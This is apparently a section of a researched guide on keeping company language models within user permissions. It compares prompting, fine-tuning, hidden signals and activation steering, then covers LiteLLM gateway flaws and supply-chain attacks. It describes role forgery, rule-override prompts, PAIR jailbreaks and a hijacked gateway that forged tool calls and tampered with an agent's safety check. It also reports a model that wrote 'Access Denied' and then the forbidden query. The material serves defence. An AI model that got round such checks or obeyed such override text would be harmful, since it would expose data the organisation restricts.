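Segal and colleagues recommend drawing a graph with a line between any two access levels that share secrets, and keeping connected levels in the same half. They suppose this is usually possible because organisations deal with many different topics, but leave testing that to future research.

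This seems optimistic for an ordinary company. HR and finance share pay bands and budgets, and finance and engineering share supplier contracts. These two links connect all three departments, so no split between them is safe. In a large organisation, if links were random and each access level shared secrets with only two others on average, about 80% of levels would still belong to one connected group. Real links aren't random, but budgets, reorganisations and legal disputes tend to involve many departments at once. A holding company with unrelated businesses might split cleanly.

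The experiments couldn't test this problem because the researchers counted a detail as secret only if it was characteristic of one access level. An ingredient had to be at least ten times as frequent in one kind of dish as in the recipes overall. Before using DOMBA, a company would have to search its documents for facts that appear in both halves, even if they are paraphrased.

### Later objections to separate weights

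*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that restricted knowledge and general abilities are too entangled to assign to different parts of a model without damaging it. It instead proposes steering a single model's internal calculations according to the user's permissions, without further training. *Permit* (2026) also intervenes inside the model rather than relying only on outside filters, and treats access control as distinct from general safety rules that apply to all users.

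The objection is strongest for a model already trained on mixed data, because nobody can remove the finance records from the company's HR-finance model by finding and deleting "the finance weights". The objection is weaker when a company separates the data before training, since Jayaraman and colleagues report that their adapters were about as useful as ordinary fine-tuning. To get that separation, Ana's company would have to discard its HR-finance model and train new adapters on the original base model.

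## Training or steering one model to respect permissions

Ana's company might want to keep its HR-finance model because some managers need answers that draw on both sets of records. Ana may also be entitled to part of an answer, such as when an office will close but not how much the closure will save. Several methods keep all the knowledge in one model and make its answers depend on the caller's role.

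### A role in the prompt

The simplest method leaves the model unchanged. The application adds Ana's role and the access rules to the standing instructions, and the model should answer or refuse accordingly. A list of permitted tools in the prompt works the same way, but all three models in Uppala's test sometimes chose forbidden tools despite the list.

How well permission rules in a prompt work depends heavily on the model. *Permit* includes a test on medical records, in which four staff roles each have four levels of access to details such as a patient's name and ID number. Without any rules, two small models revealed restricted details in about 97% of answers. Rules in the prompt cut this to 9.0% for Llama 3.1 8B but only to 42.2% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Qwen's answers also became less useful. Their F1 score, which combines the share of stated facts that were right with the share of permitted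 facts that were included, fell from 0.77 to 0.54 out of 1. A company that relies on such a prompt would have to retest it whenever it changes models.

### Fine-tuning on answers and refusals

A company can also train the model on examples of who should get an answer. Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, put a line with the user's position before each request. They trained a single adapter for the whole organisation instead of a separate one for each domain. The training data paired each request with two roles that should get an answer and two that should be refused.

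The researchers invented two organisations with 20 roles each. One had a chief executive who supervised everyone directly, and the other had four departments with managers. Given realistic requests written by a language model, the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B answered 31.2% of the unauthorised ones and refused 5.3% of the legitimate ones. When the researchers trained the same model only to output "true" or "false", the rates were 25.2% and 2.0%. Both rates of unauthorised answers varied widely between runs and organisations, with standard deviations of at least 20 percentage points.

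These averages hide a large difference between callers. The answering model refused 95.0% of requests from roles that didn't exist in the organisation, but only 68.8% of those from real roles without the necessary rights, such as an engineer asking about salaries. It also refused only 50.8% of requests with a garbled role, such as "01.02" instead of "1.2", whereas an ordinary gatekeeper can reject any role it doesn't recognise.

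Almheiri and colleagues didn't test changes to roles after training. If Ana's company created a payroll team with its own rights, it would probably have to retrain the adapter.

### Database questions under formal roles

Such errors are hard to measure when people can disagree about whether an answer reveals too much. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by testing models on database questions. The model has to translate a question into SQL, the standard database query language, or refuse if the user's role doesn't allow access to the data needed.

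They added access rules to two existing collections of questions, Spider and BIRD. BIRD has more complex databases and longer rules. Each database has four roles:

- one with access to everything
- one with access to some of the tables
- one with access to all tables but only some columns
- one with access to very little.

A fixed program compared the tables and columns needed for each question with the role's rights, which gave the correct decision. The researchers then compared three methods:

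1. **Prompting.** One model receives the question, the database's structure, the user and the rules. It outputs a query or a refusal.
2. **A two-step check.** One model writes the query without seeing the rules. A second model receives the query, the user and the rules, and permits or refuses it.
3. **Fine-tuning.** The researchers trained adapters for two models on Spider questions with the correct query or refusal for each role.

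The study reports precision (the share of refusals that were correct) and recall (the share of unauthorised questions that the model refused). Subtracting each from 100% gives the two kinds of error. The table shows them for prompts without worked examples:

| Method | Model | Unauthorised questions permitted, Spider / BIRD | Share of refusals that were wrong, Spider / BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | GPT-4o-mini | 29.2% / 23.8% | 8.8% / 35.1% |
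| Prompting | Mistral 7B | 43.9% / 38.7% | 35.8% / 49.8% |
| Two-step check | GPT-4o-mini for both steps | 13.8% / 5.3% | 10.7% / 22.5% |
| Two-step check | Mistral 7B, checked by GPT-4o-mini | 15.8% / 13.1% | 9.1% / 23.1% |
| Fine-tuning | Mistral 7B | 7.1% / 19.3% | 6.4% / 43.8% |
| Fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% / 24.6% | 16.1% / 43.4% |

Fine-tuning worked best on Spider, the collection used for training, but much less well on BIRD. The fine-tuned models had probably learned to apply the kind of rules in their training data better than rules in general.

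The two-step check did best on BIRD, but its success depended on the second model. When Mistral checked its own queries on Spider, 49.6% of refusals were wrong. When the prompts included worked examples, GPT-4o-mini's F1 score for refusals was lower with the two-step check than with prompting (0.78 versus 0.83 on Spider, and 0.72 versus 0.78 on BIRD).

The study may also have mixed up wrongful permits and wrongful refusals. For the longest BIRD rules, Klisura and colleagues report that the two-step check refused 97.4% of unauthorised questions, but also that it wrongly permitted 33.0%. For both GPT-4o-mini methods, these "leakage" figures closely match the share of all questions that the precision scores imply were errors. By the study's definitions, those errors are wrongful refusals. Either the leakage figures count the wrong error, or the precision and recall scores describe permits instead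 of refusals. In the second case, the table's third column would show legitimate questions that the model refused, and the last would show the share of permits that were wrong. The ranking of the methods by F1 would stay the same.

The models also had to write correct queries. On Spider, Mistral's share of permitted queries that returned the right result rose from 8.9% with prompting to 23.2% with the two-step check and 75.6% with fine-tuning. Much of the last increase probably came from practice in writing SQL, not from a better grasp of permissions. On BIRD, the fine-tuned Mistral model got only 34.2% right.

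Long rules made every method less reliable. The two-step check's F1 score fell from 0.90 with rules of about 2,700 characters to 0.69 with rules of about 22,700 characters. Mistral also sometimes began with "Access Denied" and then wrote the forbidden query. An application that checked only the first words would record a refusal even though the user received the query.

A company with this problem can run the query under Ana's own database account, and the database will reject it if she lacks the rights, so a language model doesn't need to make the decision. In the published version, Klisura and colleagues (2026) fairly call the task a "controlled and verifiable testbed". The results show how well models apply written rules, and there is little reason to expect models to do better with reports or conversations, where the rules are vaguer.

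### Full, partial or no access

OrgAccess, a benchmark by Sanyal and colleagues (2025), contains made-up employees, permissions and requests. The model has to choose between full access, partial access and rejection. Klisura and colleagues used it to test GPT-4o-mini with a single prompt and with a two-step check. The scores are averages of the F1 scores for the three choices:

| Difficulty | Single prompt | Two-step check |
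|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Medium | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Hard | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Partial access was the main weakness. Its F1 score was below 0.05 at every difficulty level with a single prompt, and the two-step check raised it to at most 0.17. The single prompt also scored zero for full access on medium and hard requests. The model mostly rejected requests, which is safe but of little use to people entitled to an answer.

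GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and newer ones may do better. But according to Klisura and colleagues, the original OrgAccess study found that the stronger GPT-4.1 also struggled when several rules applied at once.

### A hidden signal in the question

If the prompt states the role in words, a user can try to imitate those words. Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025), in *sudoLLM*, hide the role in the wording of the question instead. Their method distinguishes two groups, trusted experts and everyone else:

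1. The researchers divide the less common words at random into two lists, one for each group. Both groups share the 500 most common words.
2. The application authenticates the user. A small language model then rephrases the question, using mostly words from the shared list and the user's group's list.
3. The main model receives only the rephrased question. Its fine-tuning has taught it to answer questions in the experts' vocabulary and refuse restricted questions in the other vocabulary.

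In one example, the experts' version of a physics question asks which property is "essential", while the other version asks which is "necessary". A reader wouldn't notice a pattern, but the main model can learn it.

When the small model chooses the next word, it first gives every candidate a score. The method lowers the score of words outside the group's vocabulary:

```
new score = score          if the word is in the group's vocabulary
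new score = score − 10     otherwise
```

Probabilities depend exponentially on these scores, so subtracting 10 from a word's score makes it about 22,000 (e^10) times less likely relative to a permitted word. The original wording therefore rarely appears by accident. The application also rephrases the experts' questions, because a question might otherwise happen to use the other group's vocabulary.

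Rephrasing didn't noticeably change the meaning. OpenAI's o1 model correctly answered 89.2% of general knowledge questions in their original wording, and 88.6% and 88.4% in the two groups' versions. But if Ana quotes a contract clause word for word, the small model may be unable to preserve both the exact wording and the signal.

Saha and colleagues trained GPT-4o to answer medical and legal questions only for experts, then tested it on four sets of questions from outside the training data. It answered at most 0.2% of non-experts' restricted questions, but it also refused between 1.2% and 15.2% of experts' questions. After ordinary fine-tuning, without the signal their method adds, the model refused only 1.0% of non-experts' questions on one medical exam but all the patient questions from the source it had trained on. It had apparently learned to refuse questions by their style rather than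 their subject.

The signal worked less well with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, which still answered 43.4% of restricted questions from non-experts in one medical test and 36.2% in another. In their published summary, Saha and colleagues claim that the method resists prefix-based jailbreaks, in which the attacker adds text before the question, and present it as an extra layer of security. The experiments cover only two groups, and companies with many groups would need to divide the vocabulary further.

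*SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a method with a similar name, instead lets authorised users unlock restricted knowledge with an assigned secret key. Anyone who copies the key could use it, as with a static API key, unless the gateway adds it to the request after checking the user's identity.

### A written decision before the answer

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, train the model to write out an authorisation decision before it answers. The user's permissions go into the standing instructions, and any documents and tools carry labels with the permissions they require. For a question about the model's own knowledge, the output begins roughly like this:

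```
The problem is about:    finance
User permission:         HR
Decision:                mismatch
```

The model then answers or refuses. The training data covers users with the right permission, users with the wrong one and users with none. If Ana moves to finance, the application can change her permission in the instructions without retraining the model.

The researchers tested three models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. In a test of hazardous scientific knowledge, users with the wrong permission got answers to at most 0.27% of questions, or about two of the 732. But the smallest model answered 6.5% of questions from users with no permission, and 9.1% when the question demanded an unusual writing style.

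Accuracy for authorised users fell slightly with three subjects and more with 57. On the three hazardous-science subjects, Llama's accuracy was 67.8%, compared with 68.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. On the 57 subjects, it was 62.9%, compared with 69.5%, and Mistral's fell by about ten percentage points.

Li and colleagues also tried PAIR, an automated attack that keeps revising its prompt. It succeeded in at most 0.68% of cases, but this is weak evidence of security. Against the smallest model, PAIR succeeded less often than asking the question directly, so its success rate can't show how well a capable attacker would do. The same happened with SudoLM on that model, where PAIR succeeded only 6.4% of the time even though direct questions from users with the wrong permission always succeeded.

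The first line of the decision is probably the weak point, because the model has to classify the question. The model may correctly refuse when Ana asks for a supplier's payment terms. But she could ask for a training exercise for new HR staff based on a real contract negotiation. If the model classified that as an HR question, it would reach the wrong decision even if it followed every later step correctly.

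The researchers tested how much the written steps matter by inserting false ones. When they made an authorised request look unauthorised at any step, the refusal rate rose from 0% to 100%. They don't report whether an unauthorised user might get an answer through a false "match", which an attacker would try to produce.

A gateway could check the written decision by comparing its first line with Ana's rights before releasing the answer. The model would then no longer have to compare the permissions correctly, but the gateway would still depend on it to classify the question.

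### Changing the model's activations

Two methods from 2026 change the model's activations while it processes a question, without changing its weights. A company can use them only if it runs the model itself or its provider offers them.

The first is AAAC, from *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*. It builds on the finding that the same question produces measurably different activations under different permissions. For each department, the company runs a small set of labelled questions through the model and averages the activations in a few middle layers. These averages, called anchors, represent the department's typical permitted questions.

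When Ana asks a question, the system measures how far its activations are from HR's anchor. If they are close, the model answers normally, and if they are very far away, the system refuses. In between, it moves the activations towards HR's anchor and slightly away from those of other departments:

```
h' = h + 0.6 × (HR anchor − h) − 0.02 × (finance anchor − h)
```

Here h is the list of activations in one layer. Real lists have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If h is (2, 6), HR's anchor is (4, 2) and finance's anchor is (1, 8), then the new activations are (3.22, 3.56). The distance from HR's anchor falls from 4.47 to 1.74, and the model continues its calculation with the new activations.

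In tests with five departments, AAAC made prompts that impersonated other roles or disguised their instructions less likely to succeed. Against Llama 3 8B, they succeeded 9.3% of the time, compared with 27.8% when the rules were only in the prompt. A 9.3% success rate is still high when an attacker can keep trying. Answers took 10% to 25% longer than without any rules, depending on the model.

*Permit* trains the change instead of calculating it from averages. Its method rests on the finding that permissions affect only a few combinations of activations. In Qwen 2.5 7B, 13 of 3,584 possible directions accounted for 80% of the effect. The method extracts a short list of numbers z along such directions, changes them in a way it has learned for each permission level, and puts the difference back:

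```
z  = R h
z' = W z + b
h' = h + α Rᵀ (z' − z)
```

R selects the directions and is the same for everyone. W and b are specific to Ana's permission level, and α sets the strength of the change. A strength of about 0.5 worked best. Weaker changes let through more of the restricted details, and stronger ones also suppressed permitted information.

On the medical records, this reduced leaks to 0.0% for Llama and 2.5% for Qwen. Llama's F1 score was 0.83, compared with 0.85 without access rules, and Qwen's rose from 0.77 to 0.80. When the researchers added instructions to ignore the rules or pretend to be an administrator, Llama leaked restricted details in 1.0% of cases.

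The restricted details in this test were in the model's context, often as separate fields such as a name or an ID number. A gatekeeper could leave out those fields and guarantee that the model never receives them. Steering is more useful for text that can't be cleanly split into fields, such as a doctor's letter that mixes clinical and financial details.

### The results side by side

The table gives selected results for each method. "Lost usefulness" is each study's own measure, and no two studies used the same one.

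| Method and source | Model | Task | Unauthorised answers | Lost usefulness | Adaptive attackers tried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role prompt, in *Permit* | Qwen 2.5 7B | medical records | 42.2% | F1 from 0.77 to 0.54 | no |
| Fine-tuning, Almheiri and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | office requests | 31.2% | 5.3% of legitimate requests refused | no, fixed phrases on a related model |
| Fine-tuning, Klisura and colleagues | Mistral 7B | BIRD database questions | 19.3% | 43.8% of refusals wrong | no |
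| Two-step check, Klisura and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | BIRD database questions | 5.3% | 22.5% of refusals wrong | no |
| Two-step check on OrgAccess, Klisura and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | full, partial or no access | no separate rate; average F1 of 0.25 to 0.38 | no separate rate | no |
| Hidden signal, Saha and colleagues | GPT-4o | medical and legal questions | 0% to 0.2% | 1.2% to 15.2% of experts' questions refused | prefix-based attacks |
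| Written decision, Li and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | hazardous science | 0% to 0.14% | accuracy from 68.2% to 67.8% | yes, PAIR |
| Steering towards anchors, AAAC | Llama 3 8B | questions in five departments | 0.7%, or 9.3% under attack | none found | no, impersonation and disguised instructions |
| Trained steering, *Permit* | Llama 3.1 8B | medical records | 0.0%, or 1.0% under attack | F1 from 0.85 to 0.83 | no, fixed attacks |

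The figures in the third column from the right can't be used as a ranking because they measure different things. Saha and colleagues counted whether the model refused, regardless of whether its answers were correct. AAAC's 0.7% is based on how often restricted terms appeared in answers. Llama scored only 2.5% on that measure even without any information about permissions, but on the medical records it leaked in almost every answer. The two database rows also depend on the study having defined precision and recall correctly.

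Another problem with testing for knowledge in the weights is that the model may have had that knowledge before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues treated correct answers given to unauthorised users as a sign of leakage, but the original Llama model could already answer 48% of the hazardous science questions. Separate adapters therefore look leaky in their comparison even when the server uses no forbidden adapter. A company whose secrets were never public would get a different result, because the original model would not know them.

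### A learned tendency and a guarantee

These methods make the most sense when the company can't separate the knowledge beforehand. They can be applied to a model that has already learned mixed records, and one model can serve many roles. They can also make finer distinctions than a gatekeeper that has to allow or refuse the whole model. For example, Ana could get the date of the office closure but not the savings, while a manager could get both. An outside filter would have to infer this distinction from the finished text. The model can also use all its computing power to decide what to reveal, so the proofs by Ball and colleagues about filters weaker than the model don't rule out success.

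However, the weights that produce Ana's answer still contain all the knowledge. Training or steering therefore only makes the model less likely to reveal what it has learned, without the guarantee that comes from withholding a document. Testing can't provide that guarantee either. Even if a model refused all of 732 unauthorised questions, its true failure rate on similar questions could be as high as about 0.4%, and an attacker would ask different kinds of questions.

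Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on how much harm one failure would do and how often someone can try again. The company could reasonably use steering to keep finance details out of routine answers to HR staff, but it shouldn't rely on steering to protect individual salaries or the terms of a takeover. *Permit* likewise claims no formal guarantee and describes its method as an addition to existing access control.

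Every method also needs a role that the user can't forge. Saha and colleagues authenticate the user before they rephrase the question, and AAAC assumes that nobody can steal a login or impersonate another user. The gateway can take Ana's group from her verified token, but if a forged role reached the model's server, the model would apply the forged role's permissions.

Users can also try to fake a role written into the prompt, because their own text reaches the model in the same form. If an engineer begins a question with "Position: CEO", the model has to work out whether to use that line or the real position that the application added. In a test by Almheiri and colleagues, a classifier based on Llama 3.2 3B correctly refused about 70% of requests with such tricks, and 87% after training on examples of them. With AAAC and Permit, the server uses the role to select an anchor or a set of trained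 numbers. The engineer's text can't change that selection, but it can still influence the activations that the method then tries to correct.

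## How gatekeepers are bypassed or compromised

A company can write correct rules, verify every access token and still lose control of its models, because people can bypass the gateway or take it over. The gateway acts as a reference monitor, so it must check every request, be tamper-proof and be small enough to verify. It can fail to meet any of these requirements.

### Model servers open to the internet

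A gateway protects a model only if nobody can reach the model's endpoint directly. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machines, has no built-in login. By default it accepts connections only from the same computer, but its standard setup for Docker (a system for packaging programs with their dependencies) accepts them from any network that can reach the machine. An engineer who starts such a server on a rented cloud machine for a quick test may open it to the internet.

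Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, measured how common this is. From 14 February 2025 to 13 February 2026, they scanned all public IPv4 addresses every day for servers on Ollama's usual port, and asked each one that answered for its list of models and its version number. They found:

- 10,473 open servers on the first day and 16,059 on the last
- 152,137 addresses over the whole year, about a quarter of which answered on only one day
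- about 15,700 addresses (10.3%) that answered on at least 90 days.

The yearly total overstates the number of servers because a server that changes its address appears more than once, so the daily counts are a better guide. The scan doesn't show how many of these servers belong to companies or hold anything confidential. But each one responded to an outsider's request, and Ollama's interface also lets callers create and delete models.

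The owners rarely upgraded. For each of five known security flaws, Xu and colleagues took the addresses with an outdated version and checked them again at the end of the study. Only 0.43% to 2.90% had upgraded. Between 30% and 65% had disappeared by then, but even among those that remained, at most about 8% had upgraded.

The remedy is network isolation. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) recommends keeping model servers off public addresses and putting remote access behind an authenticated reverse proxy or a VPN (an encrypted connection into a private network). Ana's company should configure the HR-finance model's server to accept connections only from the gateway. It should then test the rule by trying to connect from outside and from an ordinary employee's laptop, because the rule must also block the company's own engineers.

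### Leaked keys and unapproved services

The company can't put a firewall around its general model, because it rents the model from a provider whose endpoint is on the public internet. Staff need the gateway only because they don't have the provider's key. An engineer who finds the key in an old configuration file can call the provider from home, and none of the company's rules on groups, tools or budgets will apply.

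Calls that bypass the gateway are missing from its log but appear in the provider's usage records. If the provider counts 1,200,000 requests in a month and the gateway logged 1,150,000, someone may have sent 50,000 requests directly to the provider. Automatic retries can explain a small difference, so the company needs to know how large the difference is in a normal month.

Changing the key regularly limits how long a leaked copy works. If the key changes monthly, a copy leaked at a random moment works for about 15 days on average. Credentials that expire within an hour are better, if the provider supports them. Some providers can restrict a key to the company's network addresses, so that a copy doesn't work from outside the company's network.

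Unapproved services are harder to control. If Ana pastes a leave case into a personal chatbot account on her phone, the message never passes through the gateway. The company can block well-known services on its laptops and office network, but otherwise it depends on staff finding the approved assistant good enough to use. Cheap resellers of model access are a particular risk. *Breaking LiteLLM*, Obsidian Security's analysis of the open-source gateway, warns that any relay between an agent and its model can record or alter everything that passes through.

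### What an attacker gets from a gateway

A single break-in at the company's own gateway can also expose every provider key. Before the company had a gateway, each of its applications might have held one key, so an attacker who broke into one application would have got only that key. The gateway does leave the company with fewer places to protect.

According to Obsidian Security, a full takeover of a LiteLLM server exposes:

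- the master key, which gives administrator rights
- the keys for all configured model providers, including encrypted ones, because the key to decrypt them is on the same server
- credentials for tools and agents, if the gateway also manages those
- the prompts and answers that pass through, and any logs of them.

An attacker who compromises a gateway can also change what it sends. Obsidian Security demonstrated this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The attacker's code replaced the model's answer with a forged tool call, which the agent ran on the developer's computer. The agent had an automatic safety check for tool calls, but it used the same gateway, so the attacker could tamper with the check too.

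A compromised gateway is worse than prompt injection, in which the attacker still has to get the model to follow the instruction. The company therefore shouldn't rely on the gateway for every check. An attacker who controls the gateway can remove Marco's refund limit if it is set only there, but not if the refund system itself refuses anything above $500.

Some operators fail to secure the gateway when they set it up. In February 2026, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet. They found that 294 (9.6%) accepted the sample master key from LiteLLM's installation guides, and 191 of those required no login at all (Expert Insights, *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise*). The scan did not cover gateways on private networks, which may be better managed. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes how the Wiz team then combined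 such access with faults in LiteLLM to run code on the server and steal cloud credentials.

### Faults in LiteLLM's permission checks

Researchers reported many security flaws in LiteLLM in 2026, most of which have a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue of such flaws. The flaws were of familiar types, and their effects were serious mainly because of what a gateway stores.

**Missing permission check (CVE-2026-35029).** The function for changing the gateway's settings checked that the caller had logged in, but not that they were an administrator. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2597* (2026), the project's advisory in a public database, explains that any logged-in user could read files on the server, take over privileged accounts and run code.

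**Redirected requests (CVE-2026-59823).** The gateway adds the provider's key to each request it forwards. The flaw let a user make the gateway send the request, along with the key, to a server the user chose. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* points out that this exposed the keys without any break-in at OpenAI or Anthropic.

**Users who could widen their own rights (Obsidian Security's chain).** LiteLLM first checks whether a caller may use a function, then what the caller may do with it. A list meant to narrow a key's rights could also extend them, so an ordinary user could create a key that reached administrators' functions. A second fault let users change their own role. A third let small programs written by administrators break out of the restricted environment in which LiteLLM runs them. According to Obsidian Security, each layer was written as if an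 earlier one had already done the checking.

The part of LiteLLM that connects agents to MCP tools could accept a request with an invalid credential and process it under an empty identity instead of refusing it. This let an attacker reach the tools without a valid LiteLLM key, according to *CVE-2026-59822* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

The table adds CVE-2026-42208, an unsafe database query in the code that verifies keys:

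| Fault | What the attacker needed | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-35029 | any account | 1.83.0 |
| CVE-2026-42208 | no account | 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-59823 | any account | 1.83.9 |
| Obsidian Security's chain | an ordinary user's account | 1.83.14 |
| CVE-2026-59822 | no account | 1.84.0 |

Press reports differ on some of these details. Infosecurity Magazine gives 1.83.9 as the fixed version for CVE-2026-35029 as well, based on research that the security company Check Point published on 13 October, but the project's advisory lists 1.83.0. Infosecurity Magazine also puts LiteLLM's downloads at almost 100,000 a month, while ITPro reports 97 million. The higher figure fits the security company Socket's estimate of 23 million a week, though the number of users is much smaller because automated systems download the same package many times.

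Attackers have used several of these faults. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added CVE-2026-59822 to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 2 September, according to Corgea, a software security company. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* reports that attackers also tried to exploit it on decoy servers. Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* describes about 3,900 requests from 73 addresses to LiteLLM's administrative functions. Some requests were guesses at default keys, and others were attempts to read secret files through CVE-2026-35029.

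### Limiting the damage from the next fault

Installing updates quickly is necessary but can't be the only defence. Obsidian Security reported its findings on 19 February, and the complete fix came out more than nine weeks later, on 25 April according to Obsidian or 2 May according to The Hacker News (2026). Attackers may also act very soon after a fault becomes public. VPNCentral's *Critical LiteLLM SQL injection flaw is already being exploited in the wild* reports a first attack on CVE-2026-42208 about 36 hours after the advisory entered GitHub's global database. The attacker directly targeted the database tables that hold keys.

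The company can arrange the gateway's surroundings so that a fault does less harm:

- **Incoming connections.** If only computers on the company network can reach the gateway, a fault that needs no account is open to employees and to intruders already on that network, but no longer to everyone on the internet. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-388* (2026) suggests restricting network access as a stopgap for another LiteLLM fault.
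- **Outgoing connections.** A firewall can let the gateway connect only to approved providers and tools. A redirected request then can't deliver a key to an attacker's server, even if the fault is still there. This is worth the effort because the type keeps coming back. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1547* (2026) describes one in the much older version 1.38.10, and NixOS, a Linux project that tracks flaws in its packages, lists another that LiteLLM fixed only in versions 1.88.6 and 1.96.2.
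- **Separate administration.** LiteLLM lets its administrators start programs on the server by design, so Obsidian Security recommends treating administrator rights as control of the whole machine. Someone who only decides which department may use which model shouldn't have them.
- **Short-lived credentials.** If the gateway's cloud credentials expire after an hour, a stolen copy soon stops working. This doesn't help while the attacker still controls the gateway and can obtain new ones.
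- **Independent logs.** The gateway should send its records to a system where its own administrators can't delete them. Obsidian Security notes that some code that runs on every request doesn't appear in LiteLLM's administration pages, so the company should also compare the installed files and settings with a trusted copy.

After a break-in, the company has to replace every key the gateway held, because an update fixes the flaw but doesn't invalidate keys that someone has already copied.

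### Malicious releases in March and October

A company can also install a gateway that is already compromised. On 24 March 2026, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of the LiteLLM gateway to PyPI, the public site for Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that these versions searched the computer for passwords, cloud credentials and other keys and sent them to a server unrelated to LiteLLM. The company behind LiteLLM believes the attack began with a compromise of Trivy, a security scanner it used in its build process.

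PyPI blocked the packages after about 40 minutes, but the security company Hudson Rock later linked an archive of data stolen in the attack to 2,488 corporate domains, as Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports. The attacker had uploaded the packages directly to PyPI, so a customer who inspected the source code on GitHub would have found nothing wrong.

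FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how someone used the LiteLLM owner's GitHub account to close the public warning as "not planned", and how hundreds of bots filled the discussion with spam. FutureSearch, which first reported the packages to PyPI, suspected that the attacker controlled the account. A company therefore needs a source of security warnings other than the supplier's own pages.

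LiteLLM then built a new release process with isolated environments and stricter controls. On 21 October, an attacker used this process to publish another malicious version, 1.107.0. Help Net Security reports that the attacker used one LiteLLM engineer's GitHub account to change the process and start the release, a second engineer's account to approve it, and a third's to delete the records. Requiring a second person's approval doesn't stop an attacker who has both people's accounts.

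The attacker got the engineers' access tokens from the logs of LiteLLM's own internal gateway, which was open to the internet. Claude Code sometimes includes a user's GitHub token in a response, so a gateway that logs full responses also stores the token. LiteLLM at first suspected a recently patched vulnerability. Two days after the release, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traced the attack to a master key that had been in a public code repository since May. Monthly rotation would have made that key useless long before October.

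The incident also changes the advice on logs, because a full record of prompts and answers helps an auditor but can also contain secrets that a thief could use. Ana's company could log who called which model, when and with what result, and remove anything that looks like a credential before storing prompts and answers. It should also delete the stored text after a short period.

The two attacks call for slightly different precautions:

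| Precaution | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Install one fixed version, not automatically the newest | protects | protects |
| Use LiteLLM's official Docker image | protects | doesn't protect if the image's tag points to the newest release |
| Inspect the source code on GitHub | doesn't reveal the malicious code | not a reliable check |
| Check which repository the package came from | no help with a direct upload | could have revealed a false repository name |
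| Wait a few days before installing a new release | protects | protects |

In the October build records, the source repository's name differed from the real name by a single hyphen. An automatic comparison would catch this, but a person could easily overlook it.

Waiting to install new releases also delays security fixes. A company that always waits a week would have avoided both malicious releases, which were available for less than three hours, but would have been open to attacks on CVE-2026-42208 for several days. A reasonable compromise is to delay installing ordinary releases but install security fixes promptly after testing them on an isolated machine that holds no real keys.

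### Testing the rights that users really have

A gateway's settings show what the company intended users to be able to do, but someone has to test the gateway to find out what they can actually do. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Check Point recommends confirming that users with limited roles are limited in practice.

The access matrix for Ana's company, introduced at the beginning, has three groups and five resources, which makes 15 combinations. Eight should work and seven should fail. A tester signs in with an account from each group, tries all 15 and compares the results with the matrix. The seven refusals matter most because employees complain when they lose access they need, but not when they have too much.

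This basic test would have missed most of LiteLLM's faults, because they involved administrative functions and invalid credentials. The tester needs to add cases like these on a test copy of the gateway:

| Test | Correct result | Fault it could have found |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary user tries to change the gateway's settings | refusal | CVE-2026-35029 |
| A caller with an invalid credential requests a tool | refusal | CVE-2026-59822 |
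| An ordinary user requests an unapproved destination | no outgoing connection to it | CVE-2026-59823 |
| An ordinary user makes every change their role allows, then repeats all the other tests | the same refusals as before | Obsidian Security's chain |

The last test matters because a user can sometimes reach a forbidden function through a sequence of requests. A large gateway has too many sequences to test them all. With 300 functions and four roles, there are 1,200 single requests but 108 million sequences of three. After every update, a program can test all the single requests and a sample of the sequences. This can't show that no dangerous sequence exists, so the mechanism should be small. Turning off unused features, such as programs that administrators can upload, reduces the number of functions and removes some of the most dangerous ones.

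A fix needs a test for every way of triggering the same fault. On 9 April, LiteLLM blocked ordinary users from extending their keys' rights, but several functions wrote to the same list, so it had to block other ways of doing this on 24 April.

### Copying a model through permitted questions

Even a gateway with no faults can't stop users from learning from the answers they are allowed to receive. Someone can send a model many questions, record the answers and train another model to imitate them. This technique, called distillation, doesn't require access to the weights, and each request can be ordinary and within the rules.

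Quotas slow down bulk collection of a model's answers only if one person can't use many accounts. If each account may ask 1,000 questions a day, collecting 1,000,000 answers takes 1,000 days with one account but two days with 500, and each account stays within its limit. A public provider therefore has to look for groups of accounts that share payment details, network addresses or patterns of questions. This may also block legitimate customers, since a company's staff share those things too.

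Ana's company can enforce quotas more easily because its identity provider gives each employee one account. But LiteLLM lets ordinary users create their own virtual keys, so the company has to set a quota for each person, not just each key.

A copy trained this way usually imitates the original imperfectly and contains only what the answers revealed, but that may be enough. If Ana trained a small model on a few thousand answers about HR matters and then moved to engineering, the gateway would correctly refuse her access to the HR-finance model, but she could still query the copy on her laptop. The company can watch for unusually broad questioning, such as one employee asking about every department in turn, but a patient employee could spread the questions over months.

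### When someone else has the weights

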